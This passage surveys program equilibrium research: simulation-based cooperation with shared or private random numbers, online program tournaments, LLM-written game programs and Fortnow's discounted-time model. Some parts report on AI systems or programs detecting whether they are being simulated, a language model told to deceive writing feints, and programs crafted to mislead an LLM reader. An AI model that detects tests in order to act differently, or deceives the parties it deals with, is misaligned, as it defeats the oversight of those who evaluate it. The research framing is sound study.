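Each program cooperates immediately with probability ε, and otherwise simulates one of the other two at random and copies the result. The runs form a single chain again, so they almost surely halt. If player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability q, let p be the probability that player 2 defects. Player 2 may simulate player 1 directly, or may simulate player 3, who also defects with probability p. So

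p = ((1 − ε)/2)q + ((1 − ε)/2)p, which gives p = ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))q.

Player 1 gains q by defecting and loses p from each of the other two, so defecting does not increase its total payoff if 2p is at least q. This holds when ε is at most 1/3. The players could also simulate one another in a ring, with 1 simulating 2, 2 simulating 3, and 3 simulating 1. That works for ε up to about 0.38.

Both schemes work because defection punishes everyone, so no program needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which it matters who defected first. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 each, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave the others alone, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If nobody defects and player 1 takes nothing, each player gets 6.

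Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. If player 3 defects in response, player 2 loses only 3, which is not enough of a deterrent. Player 1 must usually take 3 from player 2 as well. But if player 1's program simulates only player 3 and finds a defection, it cannot determine whether player 3 defected first or was responding to player 2. Punishing player 3 in the second case would give player 2 another 3.

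Randomising doesn't solve this. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 with probability a and player 3 with probability b, and punishes whichever player it sees defect. Even if player 3 always responds to player 2's defection, player 2 loses only 3 to player 3 and 3(a − b) to player 1. The total must be at least 5, so a must exceed b by at least 2/3. The same argument with players 2 and 3 swapped requires b to exceed a by at least 2/3, and both conditions can't hold. Cooper and colleagues show that punishing the player who was not seen defecting fails in a similar way.

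### A shared sequence of random numbers

Player 1 needs to simulate both other players, and preferably see what they did at several earlier points. Cooper and colleagues make this possible by having all the simulations stop at the same point. Every program receives the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and does the following.

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
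2. If T is zero, it plays its opening action without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise, it simulates every player, including itself, T times. In these simulations it removes the first T numbers from the sequence, then the first T − 1, and so on down to just the first.
4. It chooses its action from the resulting history, using a policy that the player has written into it.

The history resembles the record of a repeated game. The simulations with the most numbers removed form the first time step, and the action actually played is at time step T + 1.

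For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The fourth number is the first one below ε, so T is 3.

| Time step | Sequence received | Players simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, … | nobody |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.04, … | everyone at step 1 |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | everyone at steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 (real) | 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | everyone at steps 1, 2 and 3 |

Each simulation has a shorter wait for the number 0.04 than the program that started it, so no chain of nested simulations can be more than T deep, however many branches there are. A number below ε almost surely appears eventually, so the programs almost surely halt.

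If the players choose different values of ε, the same argument works with the smallest of them, because every program stops at or before the first number below that value. The programs also halt if one player submits a program of another design, provided that it starts finitely many simulations, doesn't simulate itself, halts whenever its simulations do, and removes at most some fixed number of entries, possibly none, from the sequence before passing it on. Cooper and colleagues add a technical condition about events of probability zero. By removing entries, such a program could skip a single number below ε, but not a long enough run of them, and such a run also almost surely appears.

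A simulated program cannot detect that it is being simulated, because a random sequence is still random after its first few numbers are removed.

### The running time

Although these programs almost surely halt, they repeat a lot of work. Each program in the example above simulates three players at each of three steps, so it starts 9 simulations directly. But the simulations at step 3 run steps 1 and 2 again, and those at step 2 run step 1 again, which brings the total to 63. In general, with n players and a count of T, each real program leads to (n + 1)ᵀ − 1 simulations.

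A large T is unlikely, but the number of simulations can grow faster than the probability shrinks. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is infinite if at least two of the programs have an ε below ½. With three players who all use the same ε, the average number of simulations is infinite if ε is 3/4 or less.

The remedy is memoization, which means storing the result of each calculation and looking it up instead of repeating it. All the simulations of one player at one time step have the same inputs, so the computer needs to run only one of them. That leaves nT distinct simulations, or 9 in the example. If ε is 0.01, T is 99 on average. With T at 99, three players need about 297 simulations, compared with roughly 4 × 10⁵⁹ without memoization.

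With memoization, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, if each policy takes polynomial time to process its history. As with two players, the running time has no upper limit.

### What a shared sequence makes possible

The programs can now use any strategy for a repeated game, including grim trigger. Cooper and colleagues prove that if all but one player submit these programs with the same ε, the players' expected payoffs equal the average payoffs per round in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. This holds whatever program the remaining player submits, as long as all the programs almost surely halt.

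This implies a folk theorem. For any payoffs that the players could achieve by coordinating their actions, and that give every player more than their threat point, there is an equilibrium of these programs when ε is small enough. Tennenholtz's theorem covered only payoffs that players could achieve by choosing independently. In the game of the two friends and the two concerts, the programs can coordinate because both calculate the same T. They can choose the first concert when T is even and the second when it is odd. If ε is small, each friend gets about 1.5 on average.

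The programs can also enforce unequal agreements, which the original two-player design could not. If Row is to cooperate always and Column 60% of the time, the players can agree on a schedule, such as Column cooperating in three of every five steps. Row's program can then punish any unscheduled defection.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three pirates who have plundered 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with extra gold, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split. A single lawyer is powerless against a defector.

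| What the pirates do | Gold pieces |
|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 10 each |
| One or two defect, and at most one hires a lawyer | 14 to each defector, 0 to the rest |
| All three defect | 14 each to pirates 1 and 2, 0 to pirate 3 |
| One hires a lawyer and the others cooperate | 9 to that pirate, 10 to each of the others |
| Two or three hire lawyers | 9 each |

To sustain cooperation, each pirate submits a program that cooperates if everyone has cooperated at every earlier time step, and otherwise hires a lawyer. A pirate whose program deviates at some step gains 4 if that step is the real one, but loses 1 if the real step comes later, because both other programs respond to the deviation by hiring lawyers. The second case is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as the first, so the pirate gains nothing on average by deviating if ε is at most 1/5.

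### Where the shared numbers come from

A trusted third party could supply the sequence. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that the players create it themselves. Each player picks a random number and writes it into their program, and the programs combine these numbers into a seed from which they generate the sequence. For example, they could add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the other players choose uniformly at random, the result is uniform whatever number the remaining player chooses, so no player can bias it alone.

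A real seed has finite length, so it can generate only finitely many sequences, and there is a largest possible T. A program at that point can deduce that it is not in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that with a long enough seed this would be too hard to exploit and would gain the player almost nothing, but they leave the details to future work.

Filan worried that the scheme requires too much coordination, since there are many public sources of randomness and the players would have to choose the same one and use it in the same way. Oesterheld agreed that this is a drawback the original two-player programs do not have. The programs still halt if the players choose different values of ε, but the match with a repeated game is no longer exact. If the players use different sequences, each program's simulations are consistent with one another but not with those of the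 other programs.

The players must also agree on how to treat private randomness. Each program receives a private random sequence as well as the shared one. If a simulated program reads its private sequence, the simulation returns a special symbol instead of an action, and the other programs can then punish this. Filan objected that a player might reasonably expect to be free to use their own random numbers. Oesterheld replied that it depends on the game. If a thief could choose at random which of 20 resources to steal, and the others could stop the theft only by guarding the right one, they might have to treat any private randomness as suspicious. But a player choosing a password has a good reason to keep it private. Under the current scheme, the other players could predict the password, and only the threat of punishment would keep them from using it.

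### Letting a device run the simulations

DiGiovanni and Clifton had already used coordinated stopping in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023), where players decide whether to reveal private information. According to Cooper and colleagues, the programs in that paper consult a shared device that detects how deeply nested each simulation is. At each depth, with probability ε, the device signals all the programs to stop and play the agreed strategies. Otherwise, each program simulates all the others, continues with the agreement if they all keep to it, and punishes a player who does not.

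DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a version of the folk theorem, but they assume that programs can observe more. Each program reports the probabilities with which it will choose its actions, so one simulation of each opponent reveals its whole strategy. Cooper and colleagues' programs see only the resulting action, so they have to rely on a longer history. They can respond to that history in any way, whereas DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs either follow the agreement or punish. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper for the idea that conditional disclosure can act as a commitment device and sustain efficient outcomes when players have private information.

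In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) go further and have a device do all the simulating. They consider agents, such as AI systems, that can be copied and run. The device simulates all the players together and shows everyone the result before they act. The simulated players also see a simulation before they act, and so on. Each time the device is about to start another simulation, there is a small chance, say 1%, that it doesn't, and the players at that level must act without seeing one.

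Each simulation includes all the players, so the simulations form a single chain however many players there are. With a 1% chance of refusal, the device runs 99 of these joint simulations on average. If ε is 0.01, Cooper and colleagues' programs also go through 99 earlier time steps on average, but they simulate each player separately at every step, so with three players they need about 297 simulations even with memoization. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs as, very roughly, a decentralised version of this device.

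The simulations must be nested. If the device ran only one, players who had watched it would know that they were real and that nobody would respond to their actions, so they would defect. With nested simulations, every player must consider that they might be in one. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the players face the same strategic situation as in an infinitely repeated game, so the usual folk theorem applies. With the standard payoffs, grim trigger sustains cooperation if the refusal probability is at most ½.

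Cooperation here depends on simulation as well as the shared random numbers, because a simulated player who defects changes what the real players do. A shared signal alone, such as a traffic light, can help players coordinate, but in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting whatever the signal.

Whether this reasoning is sound from an agent's own point of view depends on how the agent should estimate the chance that it is in a simulation. Philosophers disagree about such estimates in puzzles like Sleeping Beauty, where someone may wake several times without remembering the earlier occasions. In Kovarik and colleagues' setup, most of the rival methods agree, because an agent acts only after seeing how many simulations are below it, and each number occurs at most once in a given game. With a 1% chance of refusal, an agent has a 1% chance of being real, no matter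 how many simulations it has watched. This is also the chance that the current round is the last in the matching repeated game.

The folk theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. One player could use grim trigger to demand that the other accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to agree to use the device only if it makes them all better off than the ordinary game would. They also acknowledge the objection that a capable agent might find out whether it is being simulated, perhaps by running an experiment.

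### With only private random numbers

If the players have no shared sequence, each program can use the same procedure with a private sequence, which it passes to all the programs it simulates. These uncorrelated programs almost surely halt for the same reason as before, and memoization again makes their expected running time finite.

With three or more players, each program simulates a different history. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, one program may simulate a long game in which it and a partner punish Alice for defecting. The partner's program, using different random numbers, may simulate a game in which everyone cooperates. In the real game, the first program then punishes Alice and the partner's program does not.

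In the pirates game, this is enough to destroy cooperation. Suppose the pirates submit uncorrelated programs that always cooperate with one another. Pirate 1 can switch to a program that reads the number right after the first one below ε, defects if that number is less than 3/4, and otherwise cooperates. The other programs never remove enough numbers to reach that one, so it is the same in every simulation that a given program runs. In pirate 2's simulations, pirate 1 therefore defects at every time step or at none, and using a longer history does not help. Pirate 3's program uses different numbers, so its simulations may show the opposite, and neither program's simulations show what pirate 1 will actually do.

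The other two pirates can respond to a defection in two ways. If they hire lawyers, both must see the defection for the lawyers to have any effect, which happens with probability at most 9/16. Pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 when defecting and 10 when cooperating, or 13 on average. The expected payoff is at least

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75.

If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever it defects, since the first two defectors in numerical order keep the gold. Pirate 1 also gets 10 if all three happen to cooperate, so the expected payoff is at least

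(3/4) × 14 + (1/4)³ × 10 ≈ 10.66.

Both payoffs are more than 10, so neither punishment deters a pirate who defects with probability 3/4, and Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two does not help. The probability was chosen with some care. Lawyers would deter a pirate who always defects, by cutting the payoff to about 9, and defection would deter one who defects half the time, by cutting it to about 8.25.

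The same trick fails with a shared sequence because a single number determines both what pirate 1 does and what the others see. When pirate 1 really defects, the other two have almost always seen it and hired lawyers.

Private numbers are enough if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. It then doesn't matter whether two punishments happen together or at different times. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such games, which covers any payoffs that the players can achieve by independent choices and that exceed their threat points. These games include the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and the earlier game in which player 1 could take 3 from one player and give it to another. In the latter, player 2 gains 5 by defecting and loses 6 if both others see it, so cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/6.

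### How far any simulation can go

Other simulation-based programs can sometimes do better. In a trust game that Cooper and colleagues describe, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. The players want player 1 to send the money and player 2 to return $4, which leaves them with $4 and $2.

If player 1's program in effect gets only one sample of player 2's behaviour, player 2 can profit by being greedy a quarter of the time. Player 1 then sends the money with probability 3/4, and player 2 expects $2.25. If player 2 instead submits a program that always returns $4 and never simulates anyone, player 1's program can simulate it twice with separate random numbers and send the money only if both simulations are fair. Switching to being greedy a quarter of the time would then lower player 2's expected payoff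 to about $1.69. No other frequency of greed gives player 2 more than the $2 from always being fair, so the agreement is an equilibrium.

To find the limits of this approach, Cooper and colleagues define a *simulationist* program as one that uses the other programs only by running them. It may run them only against the submitted programs or other simulationist programs. Without that restriction, a program could get information about its opponent's source text by running the opponent against a third program that compares source text.

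They also require that the programs *halt output independently*: the programs almost surely halt against one another, and still do if one of them is replaced by any program that halts on the same inputs, whatever actions the replacement outputs. This rules out a program that runs forever in response to a defection. Both the correlated and the uncorrelated designs satisfy the condition.

For any programs of this kind, one can define a program's time step as the depth of the deepest chain of simulations it starts. This depth is random, and without shared numbers the players' depths are independent. A player can deviate by submitting a program that runs the original one, measures its depth, and acts differently only when the depth is at least some number t. Another program detects the change only if its own depth is at least t + 1. In their negative theorem, Cooper and colleagues show that no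 deviation of this form can be profitable in an equilibrium.

In the pirates game, this leads to a contradiction. Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects at that depth and beyond. The others cannot deter pirate 1 by defecting, since 14 × 3/4 is already more than 10. They must hire lawyers, which deters pirate 1 only if pirate 2 reaches depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 could defect at depth t + 1 and beyond. To deter that, pirate 1 would have to reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

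If the only random numbers are private, simulationist programs that halt and output independently therefore cannot make all three pirates cooperate with certainty. Programs that compare source text can do this, although text comparison is more fragile than simulation. Each pirate submits a text that cooperates if all three texts match and otherwise hires a lawyer, and a pirate who deviates gets at most 9.

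The negative theorem gives a condition that every such equilibrium must meet, but nobody has shown that meeting it is enough. In two-player games, the condition permits a broad class of agreements that both players prefer to the threat point and that cannot be improved for both at once, even by small deviations. It is an open question whether simulationist programs can always sustain these agreements. Oesterheld told Filan that the general case also lacks a full characterisation.

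Cooper and colleagues sketch a design that takes several independent samples of what each player does at early time steps and only one at later steps. It also checks whether a simulated player who departs from the agreement is merely punishing another player. They offer a conjecture, but no proof, about which equilibria this design could reach.

Such a design may have to give players different chances of reaching each depth. Cooper and colleagues describe a game between a government and 99 citizens, who want a democracy in which everyone pays taxes. To deter rare tax evasion, the government must reach great depths more often than any citizen. To deter the government from becoming a dictatorship, the citizens must be more likely than the government to reach shallow depths. These requirements conflict if every program stops with a fixed probability at each step, because whoever reaches great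 depths more often then also reaches shallow ones more often. Cooper and colleagues find other distributions that satisfy both requirements, but they do not construct programs that would sustain the agreement.

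## Contests with time limits and games that charge for computation

Anyone who runs real programs against each other has to stop them eventually, usually with a time limit, and decide what a program gets if it has not answered by then. Several small online contests have done this for the prisoner's dilemma.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a tournament of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program played every other program once, received its opponent's source code, and had ten seconds to output C or D. A program that did not answer was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector. The organiser chose this rule so that nobody would gain by failing to halt or by making an opponent fail to halt.

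*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (AlexMennen, 2013) reports a tournament with 21 entries, in which the top three scored 39, 38 and 36 and the average was about 29. All three ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winner defected 80% of the time and the other two half the time. If every program had always cooperated, each would have scored 40, one point more than the winner.

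In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) takes this as evidence that attempts to analyse the opponent's code failed badly. But luck played a large part. Three entrants submitted CooperateBots, which behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. When a participant later ran the tournament another 100 times, the order at the top changed.

| Program | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
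|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with CooperateBots, otherwise waits nine seconds and defects | 33 | 37.1 |
| Simulates its opponent, but defected in every original game | 34 | 36.2 |
| Defects at random 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| Defects at random half the time (two entries) | 38 and 36 | 32.0 and 32.5 |
| CooperateBot (three entries) | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |

The program that always defected in the original tournament scored 34, so seven of its 20 opponents must have cooperated with it. According to a participant who checked their code, five of those seven would have cooperated with DefectBot too, so defection was hard to beat in that field.

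The leader of the reruns did even better, probably because of a sample entry in the rules. The sample cooperated with any opponent that would cooperate with CooperateBot. The leader passed this test and could then defect in the real game.

Text checks and simulations both failed in some entries. The last-placed program searched its opponent's code for words such as "eval" and "thread" and cooperated if it found none, even with DefectBot. Another entrant's adaptation of PrudentBot crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself used Scheme's command for running code.

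Five years before Oesterheld's paper, a participant posted the ε-grounded FairBot before the deadline, under the name MimicBot. Another participant planned a program that would cooperate with MimicBot only if ε was at most ½, the same limit as in Oesterheld's equilibrium with these payoffs. But MimicBot can cooperate only with programs that cooperate in return, and one entrant was surprised by how few people submitted versions of it.

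### Stalling as a move

With a ten-second limit, a program that waits nine seconds leaves its opponent enough time to simulate it once but not twice. An opponent that tries a second simulation runs out of time and gets 0, while the stalling program defects and gets 1.

The stalling program's author expected these opponents to defect anyway, in which case both programs would have got 1. Stalling can therefore lower a rival's score but not raise the staller's own. Lowering a rival's score helps in a contest that only one program can win. If the opponent would have cooperated, though, the staller gets 1 instead of 3.

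Several entrants protected their programs by running each simulation under a timer and defecting if it expired. This is the step budget with a default action, and it keeps a slow opponent from using up all the program's time. However, a program that decides slowly can lose partners that would have cooperated with it.

### Simulating later rounds

In a follow-up tournament in 2014, programs written in Haskell played a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds, with five seconds to choose each move. They could not read each other's source code, but they could run an opponent on any history of play and set a time limit for the simulation. The organiser ran 1,000 elimination tournaments with the same 11 entries, and 963 ended in the same three-way tie.

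The three programs that tied used simulation to test whether the opponent would punish a defection, and generally cooperated if so. One was designed to run short simulations so that opponents simulating it would not run out of time.

A known last round helps these programs halt, because a program can simulate only future rounds. For example, a participant proposed the following strategy.

1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
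2. In round 98, simulate what the opponent would do in rounds 99 and 100 if both players cooperated until then. Defect if it would defect in either round or if the simulation runs out of time.
3. Otherwise, cooperate.

Two copies halt because neither simulates anything in the last two rounds, and they cooperate throughout. With this tournament's payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defects), each gets 300. A player who switches to a program that defects only in the last round gets at most 294, because the other program detects this in round 98 and defects three times. The simulations can stop because the game has a fixed ending, which in an ordinary repeated game undermines cooperation. The program works as long as the opponent cannot distinguish a simulated round from a real one.

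### Programs of at most 240 characters

The prediction market site Manifold hosted an iterated prisoner's dilemma contest for JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters, and people could bet on the winner. Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* gives the rules and results. Each pair of programs played between 1 and 100 games with the standard payoffs. Scores were averaged per game, so a match was worth at most 3 points. A program that took more than one second to answer was disqualified from the entire contest, which then restarted without it.

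The contest received 62 submissions. The organiser rejected eight before the start, mostly for changing variables outside their own code, and removed 12 more during the contest. Of those 12, eight had syntax errors, three gave invalid answers, and one had simulated a particular opponent. That opponent was apparently a program that shut down the whole tournament whenever it detected that another program was simulating it. The organiser removed none of the 12 for slowness alone. Two entrants set 750-millisecond timers, presumably to delay simulators, but a JavaScript timer does not pause the program.

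The winning program scored 85.5 and was the only one to beat the 84 points that each of the 42 remaining programs would have scored if they had all cooperated. It simulated what its opponent would do in the current game, and then in the next two games if the winning program defected twice. If the simulated opponent cooperated and then defected twice, the program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected, which exploited CooperateBot and protected it against DefectBot.

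To avoid a regress, the winner simulated its opponent playing against tit for tat instead of against the winner itself. An opponent could therefore have exploited it the way one could exploit the fixed-depth programs. But the opponent would have gained little, because the winner would have copied the defection in the next game. The winner's source code was also secret until the contest ended.

The winner also contained its own code for running opponents. The organiser's simulation function ran programs slightly differently from the real games, so an opponent could tell whether it was being simulated. The equilibrium proof for the ε-grounded FairBot assumes that opponents cannot tell.

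The second-placed program scored 80 by using prepared responses to particular opponents, many of which were public before the deadline. Tit for tat came tenth with 66, DefectBot came 26th with 57, and CooperateBot came last with 42. The winner's author reran the contest 100 times and found that three programs with prepared responses did better than one that analysed its opponent's code without running it. Simulating opponents was more effective than either method.

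For a second contest, Manifold raised the limit to 300 characters and changed the penalty. A program that did not answer within a second got 0 points for that game, and an opponent that did answer got 3, whatever its action. A program could therefore score as much by making its opponent time out as by exploiting a cooperator. Simulation also became riskier, because the new simulation function was much slower. A participant found that the function often timed out on simple programs even when given 200 milliseconds, and five such calls would use the full second.

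### How much the results mean

An equilibrium depends on whether any other program would do better against a particular partner, whereas a contest measures a program's average score against whatever other people submit. A program can do well by one standard and badly by the other, so the poor results of simulators in 2013 are not evidence against the theorems about them.

The rules also excluded some of the main designs. In 2013, entrants could not copy each other's code and programs did not play against themselves, so CliqueBot would have had nobody to cooperate with. Proof search was impractical too, because the program would have needed to contain a theorem prover and finish within ten seconds.

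Many entries reflected their authors' programming skills more than their ideas. One entrant submitted CooperateBot partly because it had done well in a trial contest in Python, and partly because the trial's more complex programs were too hard to rewrite in Scheme.

Prizes also affected the results. One entrant in the first Manifold contest decided that the best way to profit was to bet on a strong entry and increase its chance of winning, so they submitted three programs that helped another person's program. That program won, although its author calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without this kind of help.

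The contests are better evidence of what goes wrong when people try to implement these designs. Programs crashed while simulating others, detected simulations, interfered with shared variables and returned invalid answers, none of which appears in the proofs.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had Kimi-K2 play both sides of a repeated program game. The underlying game was either the prisoner's dilemma or one in which players collect coins on a grid. In each of ten stages, the model wrote a Python program for each player, and the two programs read each other's code and played ten rounds. Each player saw the opponent's previous program before writing the next one. The researchers ran this ten times for each pairing of player types, so each pairing produced 100 pairs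 of programs and 1,000 rounds.

The players had one of three goals: to maximise their payoff, to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to maximise it using deception where that helped. Only the deceptive players wrote feints into their programs, and mainly the non-deceptive players imitated their opponents directly. The deceptive players did not score much more than their opponents.

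Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether models could understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator for ten rounds in a row. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names and comments removed, and 84% with every identifier scrambled. Programs that acted at random were harder to predict. These accuracies come from ordinary strategies, but an opponent who knew which model would read its program could write one to mislead that model.

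In Glass, players submit strategies in ordinary English instead of programs. A language model reads two strategies and decides whether the first player splits a sum equally with the second or keeps it all. In a tournament of nine strategies, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the players shared in 55 of 81 decisions. The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares exactly when the other player would share with it, and the lowest-scoring strategy always keeps the money.

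Glass points out that Mirror's rule does not determine what two copies of Mirror do. The judge decided that they share. The game halts because the judge always gives an answer, but the players depend on the judge to choose cooperation, much as two mirror programs depend on a shared reflective oracle.

### Payoffs that shrink with running time

Under a ten-second limit, an answer after 9.9 seconds is as good as an immediate one, and an answer after 10.1 seconds is worthless. In the blog post *Discounted Time* (2008), Fortnow proposed reducing an answer's value gradually over time instead, as economists discount money that arrives later.

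Fortnow applies this to two-player program games. A player whose program answers after t steps gets δᵗ times the payoff in the table, where δ is slightly below 1, such as 1 − 10⁻¹². Each player's discount depends only on their own program's running time. A player whose program never answers gets 0. If the opponent's program does answer, the opponent gets the highest payoff that its action could have earned (2 for cooperating or 3 for defecting, with the standard payoffs), discounted as usual. Payoffs cannot be negative, since otherwise a losing player could reduce the loss by having their program run forever.

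An infinite regress is then allowed but lowers the players' payoffs. Two mirror programs get 0 each, and either player would do better with any program that answers reasonably quickly.

Fortnow's main theorem is a folk theorem. In its proof, each player writes a randomly chosen string of bits into their program.

1. It checks that the opponent's program is the expected one, apart from the random string.
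2. If so, it combines the two strings and looks up its action in an agreed table. The combined string is random even if only one player chose theirs fairly, so the players can coordinate as if they had tossed a shared coin.
3. If not, it runs the opponent's program and plays the action that is worst for the opponent.

If the opponent's program also runs this one, neither halts, and the player who deviated gets 0.

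Fortnow's programs are deterministic, so the simulation in step 3 shows exactly what a deviating player will do. In matching pennies, this lets the punisher hold that player to 0, whereas Tennenholtz's threat point is ½. The theorem covers any average payoffs the players could reach with a shared coin, as long as each gets at least what they could guarantee if the other saw their action first. The paper's formulas for this minimum are inconsistent, but the proof gives this version. For δ close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium with payoffs as close to these as desired, provided each player has some outcome better than their minimum.

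### When a longer computation is worth its cost

Suppose two such programs cooperate under the standard payoffs after taking t steps to check each other's text. Each player gets 2δᵗ. A player who submits DefectBot instead gets about 1 almost immediately, so cooperating is better only if δᵗ is above ½. If the check takes 1,000 steps and δ is 0.9999, each player gets 1.81 by cooperating. If δ is 0.999, each gets only 0.74, and defecting at once is better. With Fortnow's suggested δ, the check can take about 690 billion steps, or more than 11 minutes at a billion steps per second, before defecting at once becomes better.

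Charging for time also undermines designs that cooperate with CooperateBot. When two copies of FairBot_k play each other, each loses some payoff for the time its proof search takes. A player could avoid that loss by switching to CooperateBot, and the other would still cooperate. With δ at 1 − 10⁻¹², saving a million steps gains only about 0.000002, but that is enough to break the exact equilibrium. The other player could then gain almost 1 by switching to DefectBot. Fortnow's programs avoid this because they punish every unexpected program text, including CooperateBot's.

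Fortnow gives an example where the threat of punishment cannot make a player spend time on the check.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays down | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players want average payoffs of 1 and 3, which requires Row to play down some of the time. Row can get 1 by playing up whatever Column does, so Row has no reason to have its program spend time reading Column's. But if Row's program answers immediately and sometimes plays up, Column does better by always playing left. So no equilibrium has payoffs close to the intended ones.

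In another game, however, discounting makes an equilibrium possible. Two players each name an integer. The player with the larger integer gets 100, and each gets 50 if they tie. The ordinary game has no Nash equilibrium, because a player can always gain by naming larger numbers. In Fortnow's model, each player can submit a program that outputs 1 if the opponent's text is the expected one, and otherwise simulates the opponent and outputs the opponent's number plus one. Both players then get almost 50, and a player who deviates gets 0.

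The discount for further computation does not depend on how long the program has already run. Suppose a chess program has found a move with an expected payoff of 50, and a longer search would raise this to 60. With Fortnow's δ, the search is worthwhile if it takes fewer than about 180 billion steps, or three minutes at a billion steps per second. Fortnow argues that perfect play would not be an equilibrium in chess if payoffs were 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. Searching the whole game tree would take so long that even the payoff for a win, once discounted, would be less than the payoff for resigning at once.

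Halpern and Pass (2014) point out in *Algorithmic Rationality* that other ways of charging for computation can leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose that programs playing matching pennies are charged a small amount for acting at random, and that players cannot randomise in any other way. If the opponent plays heads and tails equally often, a fixed choice wins just as often as a random one and avoids the charge. But if both players make fixed choices, the loser always wants to switch. Halpern and Pass also give conditions that guarantee an equilibrium in games that charge for computation.
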